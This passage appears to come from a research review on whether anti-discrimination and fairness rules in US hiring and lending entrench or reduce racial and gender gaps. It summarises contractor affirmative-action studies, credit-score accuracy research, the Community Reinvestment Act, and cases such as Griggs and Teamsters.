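The survey interviews each person at most eight times over 16 months, so these figures describe changing samples of men and can't show whether a man who missed out on a job at 25 was still worse off at 30. The results for later years come only from places that adopted laws early, and the doubts raised by Burton and Wasser, and by Kaestner and Wang, apply to the whole estimate. If the estimate is correct, it shows that employers continued to avoid young Black men while the laws remained in force, but not that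 the gap would outlast the laws.

Lock-in could happen if people who lost jobs turned to crime and got records that later counted against them. *Do Ban the Box Laws Increase Crime?* reports that the laws were associated with a 10% rise in criminal incidents involving Hispanic men who were arrested. But it found no rise in property crime among Black men, for whom Doleac and Hansen estimated the larger and longer-lasting job loss. HR Dive also mentions a 2014 study that found fewer repeat offences in Honolulu after Hawaii adopted its law in 1998.

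Letting employers see information can also create a loop. In *Employer Credit Checks*, Corbae and Glover model a poverty trap in which an unemployed person with bad credit struggles to find work, and can't repair the credit without a job. When they fitted the model to the American economy, a default caused a wage loss equivalent to 2.3% a month over ten years. That figure comes from the model rather than from following people who defaulted. Still, a ban on credit checks might break this loop even if it starts another.

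## Field evidence from hiring targets after they ended

Theories of hiring quotas disagree about what happens when a quota ends. If employers met it only by lowering their standards, as in the patronizing equilibrium, they should return to their old choices and the group should lose its gains. If the quota changed how employers recruit or what they believe, the gains should last. In the laboratory, most of the gains disappeared when the short subsidies stopped. Outside it, economists can study American firms, which regularly win and lose government contracts. For decades these contracts carried hiring obligations, so the same workplaces can be compared before, during and after the obligations applied.

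### The duties of federal contractors

President Johnson's Executive Order 11246 (1965) required firms with federal contracts to take "affirmative action". According to the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), most firms with at least 50 employees and a contract of at least $50,000 had to write a plan for each workplace. For each group of jobs, they compared the share of women and minorities among their employees with the share among people available to recruit, and set a goal if their own share was lower.

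Firms had to make a good-faith effort to meet these goals, which were not quotas. Contractors in a sample from the 1970s rarely met the goals they had set. The government had barred only 43 companies from federal contracts by 2001, and it checked about 1% of the workplaces in 2004.

Conrad Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, studied what happened when the duties lapsed. Miller used annual reports from large private employers on the race and sex of their staff, from 1978 to 2004. The main sample has 36,030 workplaces whose firms started without a federal contract, gained one, and later lost contractor status for the rest of the period. Miller compared these with 161,703 workplaces whose firms never held a contract.

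The method is an event study, which lines workplaces up by the number of years since an event instead of by calendar year. In simplified form,

Black share = workplace's usual level + regional trend + effect of size + θ(j)

where j is the number of years since the firm first became a contractor, and θ(j) is the change that the other terms don't explain. If θ is flat before the first contract and rises afterwards, an existing trend is unlikely to be the cause. Miller then repeated the exercise for the year in which contractor status ended.

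| Period | Yearly change in Black share of staff |
|---|---|
| Before the first contract | −0.01 points |
| After the first contract | +0.18 points |
| Before contractor status ended | +0.32 points |
| After contractor status ended | +0.17 points |

Five years after the first contract, the Black share of employees was about 0.9 percentage points higher. It kept rising after contractor status ended, by roughly another 0.8 points in five years, though growth slowed by about half once the duties lapsed.

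At a typical workplace in the sample, with about 170 employees, 0.8 points is one or two people. But Miller calculates that raising the Black share of the whole US workforce by 0.8 to 1.3 points would have eliminated the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

A single lasting change in hiring can raise the Black share of a workforce for years, so the continued rise doesn't necessarily mean that employers grew steadily keener to hire Black workers. Suppose a workplace replaces a fifth of its staff each year, and the Black share of its new hires goes from 14% to 15% and stays there. The Black share of all staff then rises by 0.2 points in the first year and by 0.67 points over five years. Miller had no data on hires and departures to check whether a single change explained the rise.

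### Why the gains lasted

Miller offers three reasons to doubt that former contractors kept up their efforts in order to win another contract. Firms that went on to win a first contract had not employed more Black workers beforehand than firms that never won one. Former contractors' chance of holding a contract again in the following year fell to about 25% after one year without a contract and about 8% after four, yet the Black share of their workforce continued to rise. The share also rose just as fast at firms that never returned to contracting as at firms that later did.

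Miller favors the explanation that the duties led firms to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools or employment agencies. The argument builds on Phelps's model, in which an employer gives less weight to a noisier test score and more to the group average. Suppose skill averages 100 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 15, and the employer hires anyone whose estimated skill is at least 110. If the employer gives the score a weight of 0.5 for white applicants but only 0.25 for Black applicants, it hires 17% of white applicants and 9% of Black applicants, because the estimates for Black applicants stay closer to 100 and fewer of them reach 110.

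Suppose the employer adds a second test that is as accurate for both groups as the first was for white applicants. The weight on the combined score rises to 0.67 for white applicants and 0.57 for Black applicants, and the employer hires 21% and 19% of them, respectively. A hiring target makes such a test more valuable, because an employer who must hire more people from a group gains more from choosing well among them. After paying for the test, the employer has little reason to drop it when the target ends.

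The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Holzer and Neumark found that contractors used more screening methods, particularly formal ones, than similar firms did. Larger employers also screen more, and Miller found that a workplace's Black share tended to rise as it grew. In a survey of about 3,200 employers in four cities, larger workplaces had a higher Black share than smaller ones when a white manager did the hiring, but a lower share when a Black manager did. This fits the explanation if managers find it easier to judge applicants of their own race, because formal screening would then mostly help applicants of the other race. But fewer than 200 of the workplaces had a Black hiring manager, and size may affect hiring in other ways.

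Miller can't rule out other explanations. Managers may have dropped a stereotype after working with more Black colleagues. Black employees may have recommended friends for jobs, or Black applicants may have preferred workplaces that already employed Black people. Any of these could raise the Black share of employees, so a rise doesn't show what employers believed.

The study also provides little evidence on whether quotas weaken the incentive to train, because one firm's contract barely changes how much a skill is worth to workers who can apply elsewhere. Miller's results show that a target can have lasting benefits inside a firm, but the study doesn't test for a patronizing equilibrium across a whole labour market.

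### How contractors differ from other firms

Firms that seek government work may differ from those that don't, but this is less worrying because the trend was flat before the first contract and the Black share was similar at the two kinds of firm. A contract can also change hiring simply by bringing in work that requires more staff. However, Miller found that workplaces shrank around the time contractor status ended while their Black share continued to rise, and that the share rose both at workplaces that shrank afterwards and at those that grew.

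Firms might also have given up contracts because the duties had become too costly. These firms would be the most likely to abandon their efforts, so including them should make the gains look less durable than they were.

After its government contract ended, a firm was still subject to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by all but the smallest firms. A former contractor that abruptly stopped hiring Black workers would have risked a lawsuit. Miller's comparison therefore shows what happens when a firm's legal duties become weaker. The gains might not have lasted as well without any law against discrimination.

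### A longer panel with smaller effects

*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) used the same kind of reports for more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003. Becoming a contractor raised the shares of Black women and Black men by an average of only 0.04 points each, and lowered the share of white women by 0.12 points. The combined gain for Black workers was less than a tenth of what Miller found after five years.

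Miller attributes much of the difference to the method of comparing years with a contract to years without one. Suppose a firm's Black share is 10% before a contract, rises steadily to 11% during it and stays there afterward. The average during the contract is 10.5%. If the data cover as many years before the contract as after it, the average for the years without a contract is also 10.5%, so the contract appears to have had no effect. This method understates gains more when they last longer.

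Kurtulus also estimated each group's share separately for the first two periods after a contract ended. The figures below are differences, in percentage points, from firms' other years without a contract:

| Group | During contract | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.058 | +0.074 | +0.064 |
| Black men | +0.040 | +0.025 | +0.019 |
| Native American women | +0.010 | +0.009 | 0.000 |
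| Native American men | +0.018 | −0.002 | +0.002 |

Kurtulus concludes that firms maintained the gains of all four groups, but the figures clearly support this only for Black women. Neither later estimate for Black men is statistically distinguishable from zero, which would mean that a firm had returned to its usual level without a contract. The gain for Native American men seems to have disappeared immediately, and the gain for Native American women by the second period. In another test, the gain for Black women faded from the fourth year of a contract, while the duties still applied. Miller's criticism applies to these figures too, because the comparison years include later years when a firm's staff may still have reflected the old duties.

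### Police forces under court orders

Courts imposed hiring plans on many police forces after discrimination lawsuits, which provides a test of stronger measures. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal (2012) found that the plans raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and that the gains did not erode in the 15 years after the plans ended. Their earlier draft (2008) drew on 140 lawsuits and 33 years of records from 479 large state and local agencies.

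Some of this persistence may only reflect long police careers. If 4% of officers left each year, 54% of those hired under a plan would still be on the force 15 years later. But at that rate, the gain would have shrunk by almost half if forces had returned to their old hiring practices. It did not shrink, which suggests that those practices had changed.

Black employment grew significantly more slowly in forces whose plans had ended than in forces whose plans continued, according to another draft by Miller and Segal (2008). Ending a plan slowed further progress but did not reverse earlier gains.

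### Bans on preferences and Norway's board quota

Evidence from state bans is less encouraging. California banned preferences in public employment in 1996, followed by Washington in 1998, Michigan in 2006, Nebraska in 2008 and Arizona in 2010. Myers found in 2007 that employment among women and minorities in California dropped sharply after the ban, almost entirely because people left the labour force rather than becoming unemployed. Myers suggested that the banned programmes had either been inefficient or failed to change prejudiced attitudes permanently. But the study covers employment in general, and the ban directly affected only public jobs, contracts and education. Kurtulus studied state and local government staff and found that the shares of Black women, Asian women and Hispanic men fell after bans.

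Companies that had benefited from preferences in public contracting also did worse after those preferences ended. Rosa (2026), in *After Affirmative Action Ends, Minority- and Women-Owned Contractors Face an Uphill Battle*, found that state bans left businesses run by minorities and women smaller than other contractors and less likely to enter the market, but no more likely to close. This finding is about how the businesses fared, not whom they hire.

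Norway's quota for company boards tests whether putting members of a group in senior posts helps others below them. A 2003 law required women and men each to hold about 40% of the board seats at public limited companies. Bertrand, Black, Jensen and Lleras-Muney reported in 2019 that women appointed after the reform were better qualified than the women who had served before it, which is evidence against the idea that companies lowered their standards. But they found no robust evidence that other women in those companies benefited, and no clear effect on similarly qualified women who did not join boards. Because the quota remained in force, the study can't show whether companies would keep appointing women without it.

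### After the end of Executive Order 11246

The contractor duties had probably lost much of their force before they ended. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses records linking workers to employers in 19 states from 2001 to 2014. Becoming a contractor had no significant effect on the minority share of staff or of new hires. Firms just above the $50,000 threshold did no better than those below it, and audits made no measurable difference. The draft attributes these results to weak enforcement and notes that the enforcement agency lost 28% of its staff between 2001 and 2010.

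President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025 and told the agency to immediately stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action. The Department of Labor removed the remaining regulations effective 26 October 2026. In *Legislative Recommendations for Anti-discrimination and Equal Employment Opportunity Requirements in Federal Contracting* (2026), the National Partnership for Women & Families, Equal Rights Advocates and The 75 Million Project ask Congress to restore the duties by statute. They cite research showing gains at contractors, but it covers 1973 to 2003.

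The revocation's effect on hiring is still unknown and will be difficult to measure. In Miller's sample, growth in the Black share of workers slowed by about 0.15 percentage points a year when the duties lapsed. A similar slowdown now would amount to only 0.3 points after two years, or three workers in every thousand. Amano-Patiño and colleagues found that the duties had already stopped working. If so, removing them might change nothing, and stable minority employment would not show that past gains had become self-sustaining.

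Researchers also cannot repeat Miller's comparison, which relied on firms losing contractor status in different years, because the revocation ended the old duties for every contractor at once. They could compare contractors with other large employers, but the government has also put new pressure on contractors. Siler-Nixon's *Elimination of Federal Contractor Racially Discriminatory DEI Practices* describes an executive order of 26 March 2026 on contractors' diversity practices. If minority hiring falls at these firms, the cause could be the loss of the old duties or fear of breaking the new rules.

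Researchers may also lose this source of data. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which collects the yearly reports used by Miller and Kurtulus, voted in July 2026 to eliminate the requirement to file them, as Hill (2026) reported in *EEOC Race And Sex Reporting Almost A Wrap Thanks To Trump's Administration*. In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) urged readers to defend the reports before the public comment period closed on 24 August.

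## Evidence from lending and credit-score data

Lending is better documented than hiring. Credit bureaus, which collect reports from lenders, can show who applied for a loan, who got one and who later fell behind, on that loan or any other. Economists have used these records to study how well credit scores work for different groups, what happens when the law bars lenders from seeing certain information, and how often people default when regulators press banks to lend more.

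### How accurate credit scores are for different groups

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined TransUnion's credit records on 50 million Americans with property records and marketing data, and inferred people's race or ethnicity from their names and addresses. They took mortgage applicants' credit scores at the time of application and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next two years. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on (the selective labels problem), so Blattner and Nelson looked at applicants' credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans.

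The main measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

The scoring formula could itself cause the gap in accuracy between white and minority borrowers. US law forbids using race in credit scores, so a formula fitted mostly to white borrowers may miss patterns in minority borrowers' files. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the files of 364,979 applicants. They tried a separate formula for each group, and also reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

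The contents of the files explained much more:

| Type of credit file | AUC of the credit score |
|---|---|
| One or two accounts | 0.72 |
| 10 to 14 accounts | 0.85 |
| A past default of 90 days or more | 0.72 |
| No past default | 0.82 |

Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default. Blattner and Nelson sorted files by whether they were thin (few accounts or a short history), showed a past default, and included a mortgage. Together, these three features accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority applicants and others. The calculation doesn't show how much thin files contributed on their own.

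Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, because scores were worse at predicting a first default for minority and low-income applicants. This may be because their incomes are more volatile. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files leave out, did not help.

Blattner and Nelson fitted a model of mortgage lending to the data to estimate the effect of equally accurate credit scores. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. In the model, making scores as accurate for minority applicants as for everyone else would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from people whom lenders now refuse by mistake. For low-income applicants, the rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify some high-risk applicants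 whom lenders now approve.

These figures assume that lenders know how unreliable each group's scores are and account for it. The model leaves out interest rates, and it leaves half of the approval gap in place because the groups differ in their risk of default. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia and colleagues, 2022) argues that even perfectly accurate lending would reproduce racial disparities, because housing discrimination has left Black families with less wealth to borrow against. Median wealth in 2019 was $23,000 for Black Americans and $184,000 for white Americans.

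### Why a new formula can't fill a thin file

Suppose 100 mortgage applicants have identical files, each with one credit card. Half have a 98% chance of repaying and half have an 82% chance, and the lender requires 95%. From the files, everyone looks 90% likely to repay, so the lender refuses all 100, including the 50 who qualify. Changing the weights in the scoring formula or using a separate formula for the applicants' group would move all 100 scores together. The lender would need more information about each person to tell them apart.

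Refusal also keeps that information out of applicants' files. None of the 50 good applicants gets a mortgage, so a year later their files still lack the record that would have set them apart. Blattner and Nelson call this possibility "credit score hysteresis", after economists' term for unemployment that becomes entrenched. They infer it from how much the contents of a file matter, and did not follow refused applicants to see whether their files stayed thin.

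A fairness rule could break this loop. If it led the lender to approve 20 of the 100 applicants at random, about 18 would repay and gain a mortgage record, while the other two or so would default and damage their credit files.

Thin credit files may make minority borrowers' scores less accurate, but they are probably not the main reason the scores are lower. For *Credit Access in the United States* (2026), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked credit records to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. By age 30, 94% of Black people had a credit file, compared with 91% of the whole population. Black 30-year-olds had about 10 accounts on average, and white 30-year-olds had about 11. Yet in 2020 the average credit score was 621 for Black people and 719 for white people.

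Bakker and colleagues found that adjusting for the age and type of people's first account hardly changed the gap, but adjusting for late payments explained a further 65% of it. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had been at least 90 days late on some payment in the previous four years. The most common cause was an unpaid phone, television or utility bill that had gone to a debt collector, followed by medical bills. Loans and credit cards were much less common causes. Income and wealth explained at most about a third of the gaps in late payment between groups, but the place where people grew up mattered a good deal.

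Much of the gap in scores therefore opens before most people have borrowed large sums. A rule about mortgages or car loans can't have started the gap, though it may affect how long the gap lasts.

### Hiding sex and race from lenders

Lenders in the United States may not use an applicant's sex or race to decide on a loan. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used public data from an international online lender to simulate the effect of such rules. They compared three kinds of law, which Smith School of Business' *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022) sets out:

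- Lenders may collect applicants' gender and use it in their models.
- Lenders may collect it, but may not use it in the models that decide on individual loans.
- Lenders may neither collect it nor use it.

Banning the use of gender made women worse off. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, discrimination rose nearly 2.8-fold and the lender's profit fell by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing repayment rates among approved men and women. If approved women repay more often, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard.

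The harm comes from averaging women's and men's repayment rates. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and that among applicants with three years of work experience, women have a 93% chance and men an 85% chance. If equal numbers of each apply and the lender can't see their gender, everyone looks 89% likely to repay and nobody gets a loan. The lender turns down women who meet its requirement and misses the profit from lending to them.

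Machine-learning models produced less discrimination and more profit than traditional statistical models. Removing gender still affected them, because it changed how the researchers' procedure built the models, including which other variables it selected. Several remedies, such as rebalancing the numbers of men and women in the training data, reduced the discrimination. Guessing each applicant's gender from other information reduced it further and slightly raised profit.

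The 2.8-fold figure should be read with some caution. A ratio can look large when the initial gap is small, and repayment rates among approved borrowers can differ even under a single fair standard. For example, if a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%, and most approved women have a 2% risk while most approved men have an 8% risk, the women will repay more often even though the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone.

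A study of real loans avoids the second problem by comparing profits. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform's software set interest rates without knowing borrowers' race or sex. If it judged risk accurately, loans to every group should have earned about the same, because riskier borrowers would have paid correspondingly more interest. They did not:

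| Borrowers | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Women therefore paid too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. The platform did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same information about borrowers. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors. Using the corrected model would raise approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lower them by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. US law forbids lenders to use a model that includes race and sex.

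The platform aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers, so that policy can't explain why it earned less from Black borrowers and men. Differences in how people shopped around for loans didn't seem to explain it either. The test covers only pricing, so it would miss a lender that refused minority applicants at random and charged the rest a fair rate. Coots and colleagues also had to infer race from names and addresses, which may understate the differences in returns.

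Bakker and colleagues found the same pattern for race across the population, using the race people reported in the census. Among people with a credit score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a payment in the following four years. Adjusting scores for this difference would widen the gap between Black and white averages from about 100 points to about 130. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that noise in the scores can produce such a pattern without systematic error, provided the groups' true risks differ.

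Hiding race from lenders thus works somewhat like a lower cut-off for Black borrowers. It gives them more and cheaper loans, but leads to more defaults at any given interest rate. Coots and colleagues observed those defaults directly but did not follow the borrowers' credit scores afterwards, so their data can't show whether Black borrowers as a group were better off overall.

### Deleting records of unpaid debts

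In 2017, American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies, such as court judgments over debts, from people's credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds that a year later, people who had a record removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt.

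Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common and towards those in parts where they had been rare. This resembles what employers did under ban-the-box laws. Suppose 5% of people without a record default, and 25% of people with one do. Where 30% of borrowers have records, hiding them makes every borrower look 11% likely to default. Where 10% have them, every borrower looks 7% likely to default. A person with a clean history therefore gets worse terms in the first place.

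Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman studied a similar deletion of default records in Chile. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable*, Zimmerman draws on this kind of research to warn that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help". The American results are less bleak because the people whose records were removed gained, although others whom lenders saw as similar lost. Whether a disadvantaged group gains overall depends on how many of its members had records and how much lenders downgraded the rest.

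The 6% rise in card debt also matters for lock-in. Extra borrowing helps people who can manage it but may lead others to default again. The effects after one year can't show which happened more often.

### Machine learning and newer credit scores

Better prediction can help or hurt a group, depending on how lenders treated that group before. In the earlier example of 100 applicants with identical files, a lender that requires a 95% chance of repayment refuses everyone, so a model that could tell the applicants apart would help 50 people and hurt nobody. A lender that requires only 88% approves everyone, and the same model would lead it to refuse 50 of them.

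Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther raised this concern about mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version as a warning that machine learning could reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. According to Bakker and colleagues, the study used mortgage applications to show that adding more information about people's accounts would widen the gap between Black and white borrowers' scores. The people made worse off would be those whom a cruder score had grouped with safer borrowers. This fits the evidence that current scores understate Black borrowers' average risk.

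Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a machine-learning model on Experian credit files from a representative panel of a million households and compared it with a widely used credit score. The AUC was about 0.91 for their model and 0.85 for the score. The score put 41% of people in the wrong risk category, and 70% of "near prime" borrowers, who fall just short of good credit.

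Their model ranked young and low-income borrowers higher than the conventional score did, and in most cases minority borrowers too. The gains were largest for people who did not go on to default. Albanesi and Vamossy trace this to what each method emphasises:

| Factor | Share of variation in conventional score | Share of variation in new model |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts owed | 30% | 49% |
| Length of credit history | 15% | 8% |
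| New credit | 10% | 5% |
| Mix of credit types | 10% | 5% |

A young person with a short history and several recent applications loses fewer points under the new model, because the conventional score gives those facts more weight than their link to default justifies.

This result conflicts less than Albanesi and Vamossy suggest with Blattner and Nelson's finding that changing the model did little for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson used models that were only about as accurate as the existing score, and tested them on mortgage applicants, who tend to have better credit than the general public. Real thin files also differ slightly from each other, unlike those of the 100 applicants. A better model can make more use of the few facts in a thin file, but it can't supply a repayment history that doesn't exist.

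The evidence on race is the weakest part of Albanesi and Vamossy's case, because their data included each person's ZIP code but not their race. Bakker and colleagues show how misleading it can be to use ZIP codes in place of race. In 2022 the company behind VantageScore 4.0, a newer credit score, used ZIP codes to test the score for racial bias and reported none. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result, then replaced the ZIP codes with each person's own race and found the large differences in late payment described above. The gains that Albanesi and Vamossy report for young and low-income borrowers don't depend on using ZIP codes in place of race.

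Lenders can also look beyond credit files. In Blattner and Nelson's model, lenders already use other facts about mortgage applicants, such as their debts relative to income. Without that information, the gap in mistaken refusals between minority applicants and others would be wider. But extra data doesn't guarantee accuracy. Coots and colleagues examined a platform that used both traditional and non-traditional information, and a model built from all of it still misjudged women and Black borrowers.

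### When regulators press banks to lend more

The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to serve their whole communities, including poorer areas. Regulators examine banks with more than $250 million in assets every two years and smaller ones every five years. They may refuse to let a bank that does badly merge or open branches. The act targets income and place rather than race, since examiners count loans in low- and moderate-income areas and loans to people with low or moderate incomes anywhere.

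Critics have long argued that the act pushes banks into making bad loans, and some blame it for part of the 2008 financial crisis. In *Did the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) Lead to Risky Lending?* (2012), Agarwal, Benmelech, Bergman and Seru tested the argument by comparing banks that were about to face an examination with banks that were not, and found that banks lent more as an examination approached. Foote, Gerardi and Willen objected in 2013 that examiners also consider loans made long before, so an increase in lending just before an examination is a poor measure of the act's total effect. A bank that had lent generously for years because of the act would show no such increase.

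Blattner and Nelson used the same timing for a narrower purpose, to estimate how risky the additional borrowers are. They needed to assume only that banks become more lenient before an examination. If a bank makes 10 more loans than usual and later has 3 more defaults than usual, the additional borrowers' default rate is 30%. The comparison adjusts for each bank's usual lending in an area and for local conditions at the time.

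A bank has reason to postpone the additional loans until an examination is near. They are worth less to it than its usual loans, and it may meet its target without them. In 2015, a year before its examination, Fifth Third Bank waived all lender fees for people buying homes in low-income areas.

For refinancing loans, which replace an existing mortgage, 6.9% of the additional minority borrowers and 6.3% of the additional non-minority borrowers defaulted within two years. These rates were 1 to 6 percentage points higher than those for average borrowers, depending on the group. The pressure did bring in riskier borrowers, as critics say, but more than 93% of them had not defaulted after two years.

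Liu and colleagues' 2018 simulation assumed that a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repaying and falls 150 after defaulting. Under those assumptions, default rates this low would not harm a group, because a borrower with a 93.1% chance of repaying could expect to gain about 59 points. The figures also suggest that mortgage lenders were very cautious. A lender that breaks even on such a borrower loses more than 13 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. That is above the ten-to-one ratio at which neither fairness rule did active harm in the simulation.

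The comparison is rough. Some borrowers will have defaulted after the two years ended, and people who refinance already own a home and have a record of paying for it. The records cover 2009 to 2017, after the crisis had made lenders stricter, so they can't settle the argument about loans made before the crisis. An examination leads a bank to lend slightly below its usual cut-off, whereas demographic parity could push it much further below.

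### What fairness constraints cost lenders

Tests on credit data by Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that lenders can reduce discrimination at reasonable cost, but that complete fairness would badly damage profits, according to a summary in *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (Moldovan, 2022).

The cost rises quickly because each further loan goes to a riskier applicant. If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, then compared with a loan that has a 75% chance of repayment, the expected loss is six times as large at 50% and ten times as large at 30%.

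Moldovan used two sets of loan applications, one of them new data from Romania, to compare 12 methods for making credit models fairer. The comparison covered accuracy, expected profit and five measures of fairness. A model could count as fair despite some inequality. For example, it satisfied equal opportunity if the approval rates of good borrowers in the two groups differed by less than 10 percentage points. Moldovan reports serious difficulties in making these methods work in real lending, where a bank has to achieve fairness, accuracy and profit together.

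Kelley and colleagues found an exception to the usual trade-off between fairness and profit: guessing applicants' gender made lending both fairer and slightly more profitable. The lender had been losing good customers because a rule hid useful information. A lender that already has all the relevant information can't make the same gain.

All these tests apply a method to past applications and add up the profits and losses. They don't account for what happens to the borrowers' credit files afterward, which might make the lender's later customers better or worse.

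### From approval to a lower credit score

A lending rule can lock in a disparity through credit scores only if it leads lenders to approve more people from a group and enough of these people default. The defaults must then lower the borrowers' scores and leave the group's average score lower than it would have been without the rule.

Researchers have observed the early steps. Banks lend more before an examination, and the additional borrowers default somewhat more often than average. Defaults lower credit scores, and Mangrum and Wang's measurements suggest that the assumed 150-point penalty is about right for people with good credit but too large for people with low scores.

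The assumed reward for repaying has less support. If every repaid loan added 75 points, people with good credit would soon pull far ahead. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the gap grew by about 32 points in a single round of lending without any fairness rule. Real gaps are much more stable. Bakker and colleagues found a difference of 95 points between Black and white people at age 25 and 92 points at age 60. When they followed people in their twenties from 2008 to 2020, the difference between those in the second-lowest fifth of scores and those in the second-highest fell only from 134 points to 122. The simulated changes may be reasonable for one loan to one person, but they can't repeat round after round.

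The simulations also count defaults that would have happened anyway as effects of lending. Liu and colleagues counted people as defaulting if they fell behind on any account, and assumed that the scores of people the bank refused would stay the same. Yet most of the late payments that Bakker and colleagues found among young adults were on household and medical bills, which people owe whether or not a bank lends to them. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, a 61% chance of falling behind would mean that a loan lowers a Black borrower's expected score by about 62 points. If the same person would have missed a phone bill without the loan, the loan did not cause the resulting drop in score. However, a new monthly loan payment might be why someone can no longer pay the phone bill.

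The last step, that the rule lowers the group's average score, therefore remains an assumption in this research. Testing it would require following the scores of people who only just got a loan and people who only just missed one. A special purpose credit programme with more qualified applicants than money could choose among them at random and follow everyone's scores. After several years, the difference in scores between those who got loans and those who didn't would reflect the gains from repayment, the losses from default and whatever happened to the people who went without.

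## How courts and regulators have argued about lock-in

American judges have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether fairness rules undo past discrimination or prolong it. Some have argued that treating everyone alike preserves the gaps that earlier discrimination created, while others have argued that treating groups differently preserves them. Employers and lenders complain that they can be sued whether they correct a gap or leave it alone.

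### Neutral rules that preserve past discrimination

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company's plant in Draper, North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 made this policy illegal, the company dropped it but began to require a high school diploma from anyone who wanted to leave the labour department. New recruits to the other departments needed a diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests.

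In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school in 1960. It also cited another case, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that 58% of white applicants and 6% of Black applicants passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

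In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer may not require a diploma or test score that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless the requirement relates to job performance, whatever the employer's intentions. Chief Justice Burger wrote that even neutral practices are unlawful if they "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination. Duke Power had not shown that either requirement predicted good work, and white employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were doing the same jobs well. The decision created the doctrine of disparate impact, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

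*Griggs* protects people who could do the job but fail an irrelevant requirement. It does much less for people who are less able to do the job because they went to worse schools, since an employer may keep a test that predicts performance. Disparate impact law can therefore remove a barrier that keeps selection rates unequal, but it may not change a gap in qualification rates.

The Court set another limit in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). A trucking company had kept its long-distance driving jobs almost entirely for white men. In 1971, eight of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and five had Spanish surnames. Seniority as a long-distance driver determined priority in bidding for routes and protection from layoffs, so anyone who transferred from another job started at the bottom.

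The Court gave the example of a Black man who was qualified to be a long-distance driver in 1958, had to work as a city driver because of his race, and finally transferred in 1971. He would always have less seniority than white long-distance drivers hired between 1958 and 1970. The Court accepted that such a system perpetuates discrimination and would probably fail under *Griggs*. But Title VII protects genuine seniority systems, and the Court held that this protection applies even when a system carries forward discrimination from before the act. Workers discriminated against after the act took effect could still claim the seniority they had lost.

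*Teamsters* is a clear case of lawful lock-in. Congress had chosen to protect the expectations of existing workers, even though this let some effects of past discrimination last for the rest of a worker's career.

### Preferences that prolong the need for them

Justice Clarence Thomas has argued the opposite in several separate opinions, none of which is a holding of the Court. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a case about preferences in federal contracting, he wrote that such programmes mark minorities with a "badge of inferiority" and may lead them to develop "dependencies". The stigma argument resembles Loury's point that outsiders who know about a lower standard will think less of everyone who might have benefited from it.

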